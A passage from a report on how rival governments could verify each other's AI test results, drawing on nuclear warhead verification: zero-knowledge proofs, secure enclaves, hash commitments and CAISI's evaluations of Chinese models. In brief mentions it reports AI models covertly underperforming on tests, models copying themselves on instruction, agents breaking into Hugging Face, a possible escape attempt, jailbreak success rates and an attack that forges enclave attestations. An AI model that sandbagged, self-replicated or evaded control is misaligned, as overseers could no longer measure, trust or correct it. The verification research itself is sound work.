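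where *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are the uncertainties of the two measurements. If an alarm sounds at a discrepancy of 3, chance alone will set it off for about one genuine object in 370.

| Object compared with the reference | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Same uranium object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| Lead in place of thin uranium, two measurements | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Lead in place of thick uranium | 10.7 |
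| Lead in place of half the thick uranium | 4.6 |

Each object took about an hour to measure. Real warheads are much thicker than these plates, and the MIT group estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would take 15 minutes to five hours per measurement. The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the monitor sees the masked readings and might be able to infer something from them. Adding more plates of unknown thickness would make this harder.

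A later MIT system uses slow neutrons and took about five minutes per object in tests with molybdenum and tungsten. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) found that the system rejected objects with the wrong mix of metals. They also built a box that looked the same as the genuine cylinder from the front, and detected the fake by turning both objects 45 and 90 degrees. Because a warhead's explosives block most slow neutrons, the host would first have to remove the plutonium core.

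Sandia's researchers objected that the Princeton and MIT methods both put secret information into the equipment, so the monitor cannot examine all of the equipment. Peter Marleau's team avoided this by placing two objects on opposite sides of one detector. A mask with a barrier opposite each opening turns around the detector. As the mask blocks part of the radiation from one object, it lets through the same part from the other. If the objects are identical, the total count stays constant.

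The method was tested successfully on plutonium dioxide hemispheres at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017). But if the two objects are slightly out of line, the count can reveal their outlines, so the team later hid it and showed inspectors only whether it had gone above or below agreed limits. In 20 laboratory trials, the system raised alarms for non-identical objects about as often as its models predicted (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues 2025, *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*).

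In August 2025 the team took its equipment to Pantex, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, and measured two weapon-like assemblies that contained no explosives. Marleau (2025) writes in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the system confirmed identical items and told different ones apart, but gives no error rates. The plan allowed the team to simulate a matching pair by measuring one object twice, which is easier than comparing two separately built warheads with small manufacturing differences.

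*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier with no digital electronics. It has about 500 resistors, transistors and other parts, each about a centimetre across, which inspectors can X-ray or break open. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed energy ranges and shows the totals on a row of lights. It distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium. The detector and the neutron source still need separate authentication. The paper also cites a study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the MIT work, so scientists in both the United States and China know these methods.

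### Proving an AI model's score

Comparing AI models is easier than comparing warheads in one respect, because two copies of a model either have the same hash or they don't, with no scatter or physical misalignment to allow for. The host can publish the hash of its secret weights and prove that the model with that hash achieved a particular score.

Checking a calculation often takes much less work than repeating it. Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a host claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. The ordinary calculation takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of zeros and ones, *v*, and compare *A* × (*B* × *v*) with *C* × *v*, which takes 300 million. If *C* is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 random columns leave less than one chance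 in a million of missing it. Zero-knowledge proofs combine similar random checks with cryptography that hides the numbers.

Tobin South and colleagues applied such proofs to AI evaluation in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their method, which they demonstrated on small models, combines proofs of individual answers into a certificate that a model with fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on public questions. The same year, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* proved a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 1,000 answers would take up to 250 hours on one processor.

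Later systems have mostly tried to make the work easier to divide. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proves small pieces of a calculation separately and merges the results into one proof, whose size does not grow with the model. It also reuses part of the work, since the weights stay the same from one question to the next. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. A monitor could save time by checking only some layers, but if it chose six of the 12 at random, it would miss a change to a single layer half the time.

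These proofs are still far too slow for everyday use with the largest models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and put their cost orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. Delay could matter less under a treaty than in a chat service, because governments might accept waiting a week for proof of an important test. But many tests of dangerous abilities now have a model work for hours on a computer network, which takes far more calculation than 1,000 short answers.

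*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor see the model's design, the test text, a commitment to the weights (which works like a hash) and one claimed number. The weights and the intermediate calculations stay secret. The same method can compare two versions of a model, so a host might use it to show how much a model's score changed after an update.

A single score between 0 and 1,000 can reveal about ten bits of information, while a result of "below the limit" or "above the limit" reveals at most one. A monitor that could choose thousands of tests might learn a good deal about a model from exact scores. Negotiators could therefore limit the number of tests and have the host prove only that the score is below a threshold, much as the British-Norwegian barrier shows only whether a ratio is above one.

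Sometimes the monitor needs to see more than a score, such as the transcript of a test, which can contain instructions for making a weapon or details of the host's software. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device for warhead monitoring that signs sensor data before the host reviews it. The host can then black out sensitive parts, and the monitor can still trust the rest. A similar device could sign each answer in a transcript separately, so that the monitor could verify the answers left visible and count the missing ones.

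A zero-knowledge proof of a score shows which committed weights produced it and that nobody altered the result, but not that the test was sound. For example, the host could prove that its model failed a hacking test after giving it poor instructions and no tools. If the proof covers the instructions, the monitor can at least see that they were poor.

### Evaluations in a secure enclave

With most of these proofs, the host has to see the questions in order to run the model. It could train the model on them before the next test, or learn from them what the monitor knows about biological weapons. A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor, can keep both the questions and the weights secret:

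1. The two sides agree on a test program, inspect it and record its hash.
2. The host sends in the weights and the monitor sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test.
4. The processor signs a statement with the hashes of the program, weights and questions, along with the score.
5. The enclave erases everything else.

Attestable Audits, a prototype that researchers at the University of Cambridge published in 2025, uses enclaves in this way. The researchers used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs because the processor runs the model normally. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

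The signed statement can confirm the same facts as a zero-knowledge proof, but the monitor has to trust the processor as well as the mathematics. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign such statements. Someone with these keys can make an unprotected computer appear to be a secure enclave. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a host would have if the test took place on its premises. The server would need to be protected by tamper detectors, inspectors or cameras, as a seismometer would.

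Choosing a processor is also difficult for rivals. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, so officials in Beijing might suspect that Washington could obtain their signing keys. Random selection would help less than it does with simple instruments, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a monitor cannot check them all. As in Simmons's chain, each side could supply a processor, and the monitor would accept a score only if both processors signed it. The host would then have to load its weights onto a processor that its rival supplied.

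That processor could leak secrets through its signatures. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, contains 800 billion bits. At 200 hidden bits per signature, leaking the whole model would take four billion signatures. But the key that decrypts the weights is typically only 256 bits long, so two signed test results could leak it, and a monitor that had also intercepted the encrypted weights would then have the entire model. The host should therefore insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message under a given key.

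### Commitments before the test

Two governments can gain some protection with hashes alone if they publish them in the right order. The host first publishes the hash of its weights, so that any later training on the questions would change the hash. The monitor then publishes the hash of its questions, so it cannot replace them with harder ones without changing that hash. An inspector or an enclave can later check both files against the hashes.

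A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the file's contents. If a host published the hash of a result that was either "pass" or "fail", a rival could calculate the hash of each word and see which one matched. The host can prevent this by adding a long random string to the result before calculating the hash. It then reveals the string along with the result.

Commitments can also expose some omissions. Suppose the host must register every test before it begins, and each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If the host later deletes the entry for a bad result, the hash in the next entry will no longer match. The monitor can also count the entries to know how many results to expect, just as launch notices showed how many telemetry tapes to expect. But satellites can't detect an unregistered test as they could an unannounced missile launch. A developer can copy its model to an unregistered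 computer, run a hundred tests there, and then register only the one it expects to pass.

### Which model is in use

None of these methods shows that the tested weights are the ones the developer uses. For warheads, the monitor can take its reference from a missile on duty. The closest equivalent for AI would be copying the weights from a randomly chosen server while it is answering customers, but few developers would allow that.

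A monitor can get weaker evidence by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference copy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently each time, but its answers have characteristic frequencies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether answers from online services differed from those of reference copies by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per question, its best test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a change to the model. Of 31 services tested that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

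These differences may have been innocent, because providers often compress models to save money. But they show that a model's name doesn't reliably tell customers which version they are getting. For a closed model, inspectors would have to collect the reference answers during the official evaluation, ideally inside the enclave. They could then put the same questions to the public service, using ordinary accounts because a host that recognised the inspectors' accounts could send their questions to the tested model and everyone else's to another.

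The comparison also works only for services that the monitor can reach. Developers use some models internally for months before releasing them, and armed forces may run versions without the public guardrails. A rival government may worry most about those models, but it cannot query them.

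## How rival states test each other's AI models now

No government is known to have used a zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave to convince a rival of an AI test result. But governments can test any model whose weights the developer has published. An American evaluator can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on American computers and test it for months without telling anyone in China. As with monitoring by satellite or seismometer, this requires no help from the country being monitored. The evaluator also gets a complete working copy of the model, whereas a satellite photograph of a missile silo shows only the outside.

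### American tests of Chinese models

The American testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The comparison used 19 *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

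- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
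- The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His department runs CAISI, which wrote the report, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish such evaluations. Chinese readers therefore had reason to distrust the choice of tests, even if every number was right.

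CAISI went on to test more Chinese models:

| Published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tested with Britain) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well below the best American models |

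The later reports are less triumphant and explain more of the method. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators worked as follows:

1. They downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without using the service of the developer, Z.ai.
2. They chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to be offering that version to its customers.
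3. They used the settings that Z.ai recommended.
4. They repeated two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores, and got matching results.
5. They then ran CAISI's own tests.

Because the evaluators did not use Z.ai's service, the company could not swap the model or watch the test. In the fourth step, CAISI checked its set-up against a published score, much as a seismologist calibrates measurements against an explosion of known yield. A mismatch would have meant that either the set-up or the published score was wrong.

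### Correct scores and selective ones

According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The disagreement came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's declaration may have been what nuclear inspectors call correct but incomplete.

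The table shows part of CAISI's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Skill | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software engineering | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79% | 74% |
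| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 90% |

Two of the three largest gaps are on private questions. This may be because DeepSeek's training data contained answers to public questions, whether or not the company intended it. The private tasks may also be harder for the model. The hacking result shows that a large gap can appear on a public benchmark too, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from a sample of the tasks.

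Private questions protect a test from cheating but make its results harder for a rival to trust. A Chinese institute can't repeat PortBench, just as outsiders in the 1980s couldn't check the US government's secret yield curve. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. Publishing a hash of both the list and the questions beforehand would let CAISI prove this later.

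To turn many scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the difficulty of the task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 are about 14 times as high. It should solve 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. The lag is the time since American models were at DeepSeek's level. It depends on which tasks go into the calculation and how much weight each subject gets, so "eight months" is less precise than it sounds.

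Some of CAISI's findings favour the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the publicly known attacks it tried. An evaluator that wanted only to disparage Chinese products could have left these results out, so including them makes the unfavourable findings somewhat more believable. Britain's institute also found similar lags when it tested both models' hacking abilities. Beijing would not regard a close American ally as neutral, but the models' weights are public, so Chinese institutes could rerun the public tests and look for mistakes.

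### How settings change the score

GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for them. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because evaluators use different instructions, different software around the model and different limits on how much text it may produce. CAISI also published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. The first was 21.4%, and the second, in a comparison published later that month, was 24%. Chance or a small change in the set-up could explain the difference.

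The language used in a test can greatly change the result. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points. In English the figure was 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic it was lower still. A tester who worked only in English would have concluded that the model was relatively uncensored.

Some models also recognise tests or underperform without saying so, as OpenAI reported of its own GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

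CAISI has an incentive to elicit Chinese models' capabilities weakly, which would make American developers look further ahead, and an incentive to elicit them strongly, which would make the models look more dangerous. A rival that suspected either motive would need the full test settings to check, and CAISI published most of them for GLM-5.2.

### When the weights are not yet public

The developer decides whether and when to publish a model's weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published their test results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its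 overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and this estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes could say with confidence that the model was able to take over a small, badly defended network, but not how often it would succeed.

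American evaluators would lose most of their current access to Chinese models if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights, and no promise protects that access. American satellite monitoring of the Soviet Union was more secure, because the Soviets could not stop the satellites from passing overhead and promised under SALT not to interfere with them.

### China's response and Chinese tests

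The Chinese government does not seem to have answered CAISI's evaluations point by point, and its public remarks have been more general. In February 2025, before the DeepSeek evaluation, a foreign ministry spokesperson defended open-source AI as a way to share the technology's benefits among countries, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). China's commerce ministry later accused Washington of politicising technology and stigmatising Chinese companies, but it was responding to threats of sanctions over *distillation* (training one model on another's output), not to any test result.

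Chinese researchers have tested American models as well. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a team at Fudan University gave two open-weight models software tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and a model from China's Alibaba did so in 90%. The team could run this experiment on the American model because Meta had published its weights, which the model needs to copy itself.

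*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's tests of a broader group of American and Chinese models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and deception. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", beyond which it thought developers should suspend work, but it could not rule out that most had crossed a lower warning line on biological and chemical risks. Its conclusions applied to both countries' models, whereas CAISI's reports are mainly about how far China is behind. Beijing does not appear to have published a government evaluation that singles out American models in the same way.

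### The closed American models

The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese evaluator has to send its questions to a service the developer controls. The developer can record the questions, change the model from one day to the next, or close the account. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, as Asia Society recounts, so for a time no Chinese institute could lawfully have tested it.

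CAISI has better access to American models than any foreign customer. When it compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5, it used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. This reduced refusals, so CAISI could better measure what the models could do. A Chinese tester using the public versions, which have those safeguards, might record a refusal where CAISI recorded a successful attack.

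CAISI reported that Mythos Preview, which is less restricted than the public version, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench. Beijing can't check this declared score, even though the benchmark is public. If Chinese researchers tested the public version and got a lower score, they would not know whether CAISI had exaggerated or the safeguards had lowered the result.

The comparison of safeguards is also uneven. CAISI tested American models with the filters their developers add to the public service, but tested downloaded Chinese models without added filters, the way a private user would run them. CAISI warned that the Chinese developers' online services might give different results. Its method is reasonable for deciding whether to run a Chinese model at home, but less so for judging how carefully a Chinese company protects its service.

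For some risks, the downloaded version of a model is the one that matters, because anyone with the weights can retrain or edit it to remove its refusals. CAISI did not do this to GLM-5.2, and notes that its results therefore show only the minimum risk of misuse. A monitor could remove the refusals itself to measure the worst case, but no outsider can do this to a closed American model.

Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, according to Asia Society. Officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for sensitive technology, since an American company that handed over its model's weights would be giving away its product. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off between verification and security in weapons inspections.

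### Joint tests without China

In November 2024 a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network held three joint exercises in its first year:

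- **November 2024:** American, British and Singaporean evaluators tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text it had been given.
- **February 2025:** Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Mandarin, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu.
- **July 2025:** Members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on hacking.

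The evaluators learned from the first exercise that small differences in method, or in how developers make a model run more efficiently, could change the results, so CAISI's choice of a compressed version of GLM-5.2 needed checking.

For the second exercise, the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the scoring both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants used both people and a language model to judge the answers, and their judgments sometimes differed. Two governments could therefore get different results from the same transcripts if they scored them in different ways.

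Participants in the third exercise mainly studied how to test agents and did not set out to rank models. An agent may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails, so evaluators have to agree on many more settings than they do for a single question and answer.

These exercises resemble the seismologists' trials that preceded the CTBT, but those trials included both sides of the Cold War. China took no part in the AI exercises, and the report on the second exercise does not list the United States as a participant. The network has published its key practices and open questions, as NIST announced, so Chinese institutes can at least read and copy the methods.

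American and Chinese evaluators could hold a joint exercise using open-weight models from both countries. The two sides would download the same models, agree on the settings, and compare results. This would measure how much their methods differ, much as the Joint Verification Experiment compared measurements of the same explosion. The exercise would reveal no secrets, but it also would not show whether either side reports honestly on its closed models.

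### The US-China dialogue on AI

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about testing, but not to verify each other's tests. They held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, though neither man's office evaluates models.

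After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026; Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says*, 2026). Sharing methods would help each side understand the other's results but would not involve sharing the results themselves.

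The known outcome of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was narrower. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a computer program chose a target, so neither government has an obvious way to check whether the other is complying.

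It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the promised November round. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the round as set for November. It proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appears to have published a result from a separate session or any agreement to exchange test data.

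Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. She therefore classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. Its closest Cold War counterparts are hotlines and advance notices of missile launches.

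Such a channel can be useful between governments that distrust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that it requires governments only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. But according to the same article, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

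The monitor could check some alerts against its own evidence. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Such an attack leaves records on the victim's computers, so a government that failed to report one would risk exposure, as it would if it launched a missile without notice. But a model that tried to escape its developer's control during a private test might leave no trace outside the laboratory. A rival would then learn of it only if the host sent an alert or someone leaked the result.

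## Arguments over whether the nuclear experience applies to AI

Writers on this question agree that AI models differ from nuclear weapons, but they disagree about which parts of the nuclear experience still apply when the object being tested is software. Most of them address a broader problem than whether test results can be trusted. They ask how rivals could verify an AI treaty, often by counting chips or monitoring large data centres, and their arguments about chips may not apply to test scores.

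### The case for transfer

Baker made an early case for optimism in 2023, while working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He listed the objections that states would probably raise to AI inspections and asked whether they had overcome similar ones in nuclear arms control:

- **Secrecy.** Nearly all states told the International Atomic Energy Agency where their nuclear energy facilities were, and some accepted inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs.
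- **Cost.** By his rough calculation, inspecting the chips in large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors. They grew to cover all declared facilities in a state, and in the 1990s the agency began to look for secret ones. An incomplete system for AI could grow in the same way.

Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways of checking chips, and his argument covers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. A tamper-evident log on a chip could show what the chip had calculated, but not whether a tester had tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. His argument is therefore more useful for judging whether a record of test results is genuine than whether the measurement is sound.

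Dong argues that Washington and Beijing should cooperate first and rebuild trust afterwards, the reverse of what people often suggest. Cold War arms control did not wait for trust, because satellites, seismometers and inspections reduced the need for it. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere could likewise start deciding now which abilities to test and what evidence to require before a model's release.

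The record partly supports Dong. SALT I worked with satellites alone, despite deep suspicion. But the INF inspections came only after Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy, and Russia stopped sending New START data within about a year of invading Ukraine. Governments that distrusted each other could exchange data as long as both wanted the agreement to last.

Twelve Chinese and Western authors took up the question in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit. The paper examines how governments can turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, such as "The model with this hash solved fewer than 20% of these tasks under these settings" rather than "This model is safe."

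Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Examples would presumably be an inspector's visit, a zero-knowledge proof and a recorder built into a data centre, respectively. A rival might need all three to verify a single test result. The inspector could see how the evaluators ran the test, the proof could tie the score to particular weights, and the recorder could show whether those weights were in use. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and still need research and testing.

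### The case for caution

Daley thinks the familiar problems of verification compound one another in AI, so solving one can make another worse. Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but the same thing could happen with test results. Suppose a host reports a low score on a hacking test and the monitor suspects weak elicitation. The monitor asks for the transcripts, but the host fears they would reveal its best prompting methods and sends a summary instead. Officials in the monitor's capital who dislike the arrangement then call the summary worthless and demand the weights, which makes the host more fearful.

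Better analysis can speed up this cycle because it reveals more about both the host's compliance and its methods. Daley proposes designing the channel so that the agreed answer can be separated from everything else and the host can check what information left the building. The INF Treaty's missile sensor worked roughly this way, which suggests that negotiators can slow the cycle when they know exactly what they need to learn. Daley doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work for a whole AI agreement against a hostile state.

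Daley also sees a difference in the rivals' motives. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each superpower accepting that it would remain vulnerable to the other's weapons. A government that believes a lead in AI will bring lasting dominance has much less reason to reassure a rival. Exchanging test results would constrain the leader less than a limit would, but the leader might still prefer to keep its rival uncertain.

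In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against treating verification as an engineering problem, since the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, as Gallagher had found for test bans. They also complain that people writing about AI confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, whereas arms control lets states judge each other's compliance with a shared agreement. Arms control is the closer precedent for an American AI evaluation that Beijing has to believe.

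Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain. These works repeatedly mention the same differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it gives analysts a vocabulary, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and can usefully show that a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

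That is a reasonable defence of studying the analogy, but it doesn't show which mechanism a government should copy. Hatz also selected works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so they were likely to contain some. The differences between nuclear weapons and AI have to be examined separately.

### Explosions obey physics, scores depend on effort

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) raises perhaps the most basic objection. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Trained experts on either side could check the readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, see no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do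 before it does it. Researchers are trying to trace how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, but their methods do not yet give evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

One reply is that nuclear measurements looked less objective at the time than they do now. In the 1980s, analysts could estimate a yield of 150 kilotons or more than 400 from the same seismic waves, depending on the curve they used to convert the signal to yield. Each explosion had a true yield, but scientists needed calibration to estimate it accurately. AI evaluators could also calibrate their methods, using models that both sides can run.

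The reply answers only part of the objection. A bomb has one yield, and a cable beside it can measure that yield independently of distant seismometers. A model's ability to break into a network depends on its tools, its instructions and the time it gets, and evaluators have no comparable independent measurement. They can show that a model has at least a given level of ability. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a 2026 position paper, makes a stronger form of the objection in its title and calls for evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

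Some writers on treaties avoid the problem by measuring something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in, because the science of AI safety is so undeveloped that approval of a developer's safety argument isn't an easy goal to discuss. That may be sensible for a treaty on training, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know whether a particular model can design a pathogen.

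The objection applies much more to claims of safety than to claims of danger, because if a Chinese institute published a successful attack in full, American evaluators could try to repeat it.

### Adjusting one institute's score to another's

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese and an American institute download the same open-weight model and give it the same set of hacking tasks. The Chinese institute gets a score of 40% and the American one 52%. The American institute then reports 60% for a closed American model that the Chinese institute cannot test. Calibration could help officials in Beijing estimate what score their own institute would have reported for that model.

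They could simply subtract the 12-point gap and get 48%. But subtraction fails near the ends of the scale. A closed model with an American score of 8% would end up at minus 4%. It is safer to compare odds, meaning the ratio of successes to failures:

odds for the Chinese score = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667

odds for the American score = 0.52 / 0.48 = 1.083

ratio = 1.083 / 0.667 = 1.625

The American institute's odds are 1.625 times as high as the Chinese institute's for the same model. Dividing the closed model's odds by this ratio gives

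adjusted odds = (0.60 / 0.40) / 1.625 = 0.923

adjusted score = 0.923 / 1.923 = 48%

The result matches simple subtraction here because all the scores are near the middle. An American score of 8% would become about 5%.

Correcting for the hot rock under Nevada brought seismologists closer to the real yield, but the adjustment here only translates one institute's result into the other's terms. Neither 48% nor 60% is the model's true ability. If the American score was higher because of better elicitation, 60% is the better guide to what the model can do, and it should matter more to an official worried about attacks.

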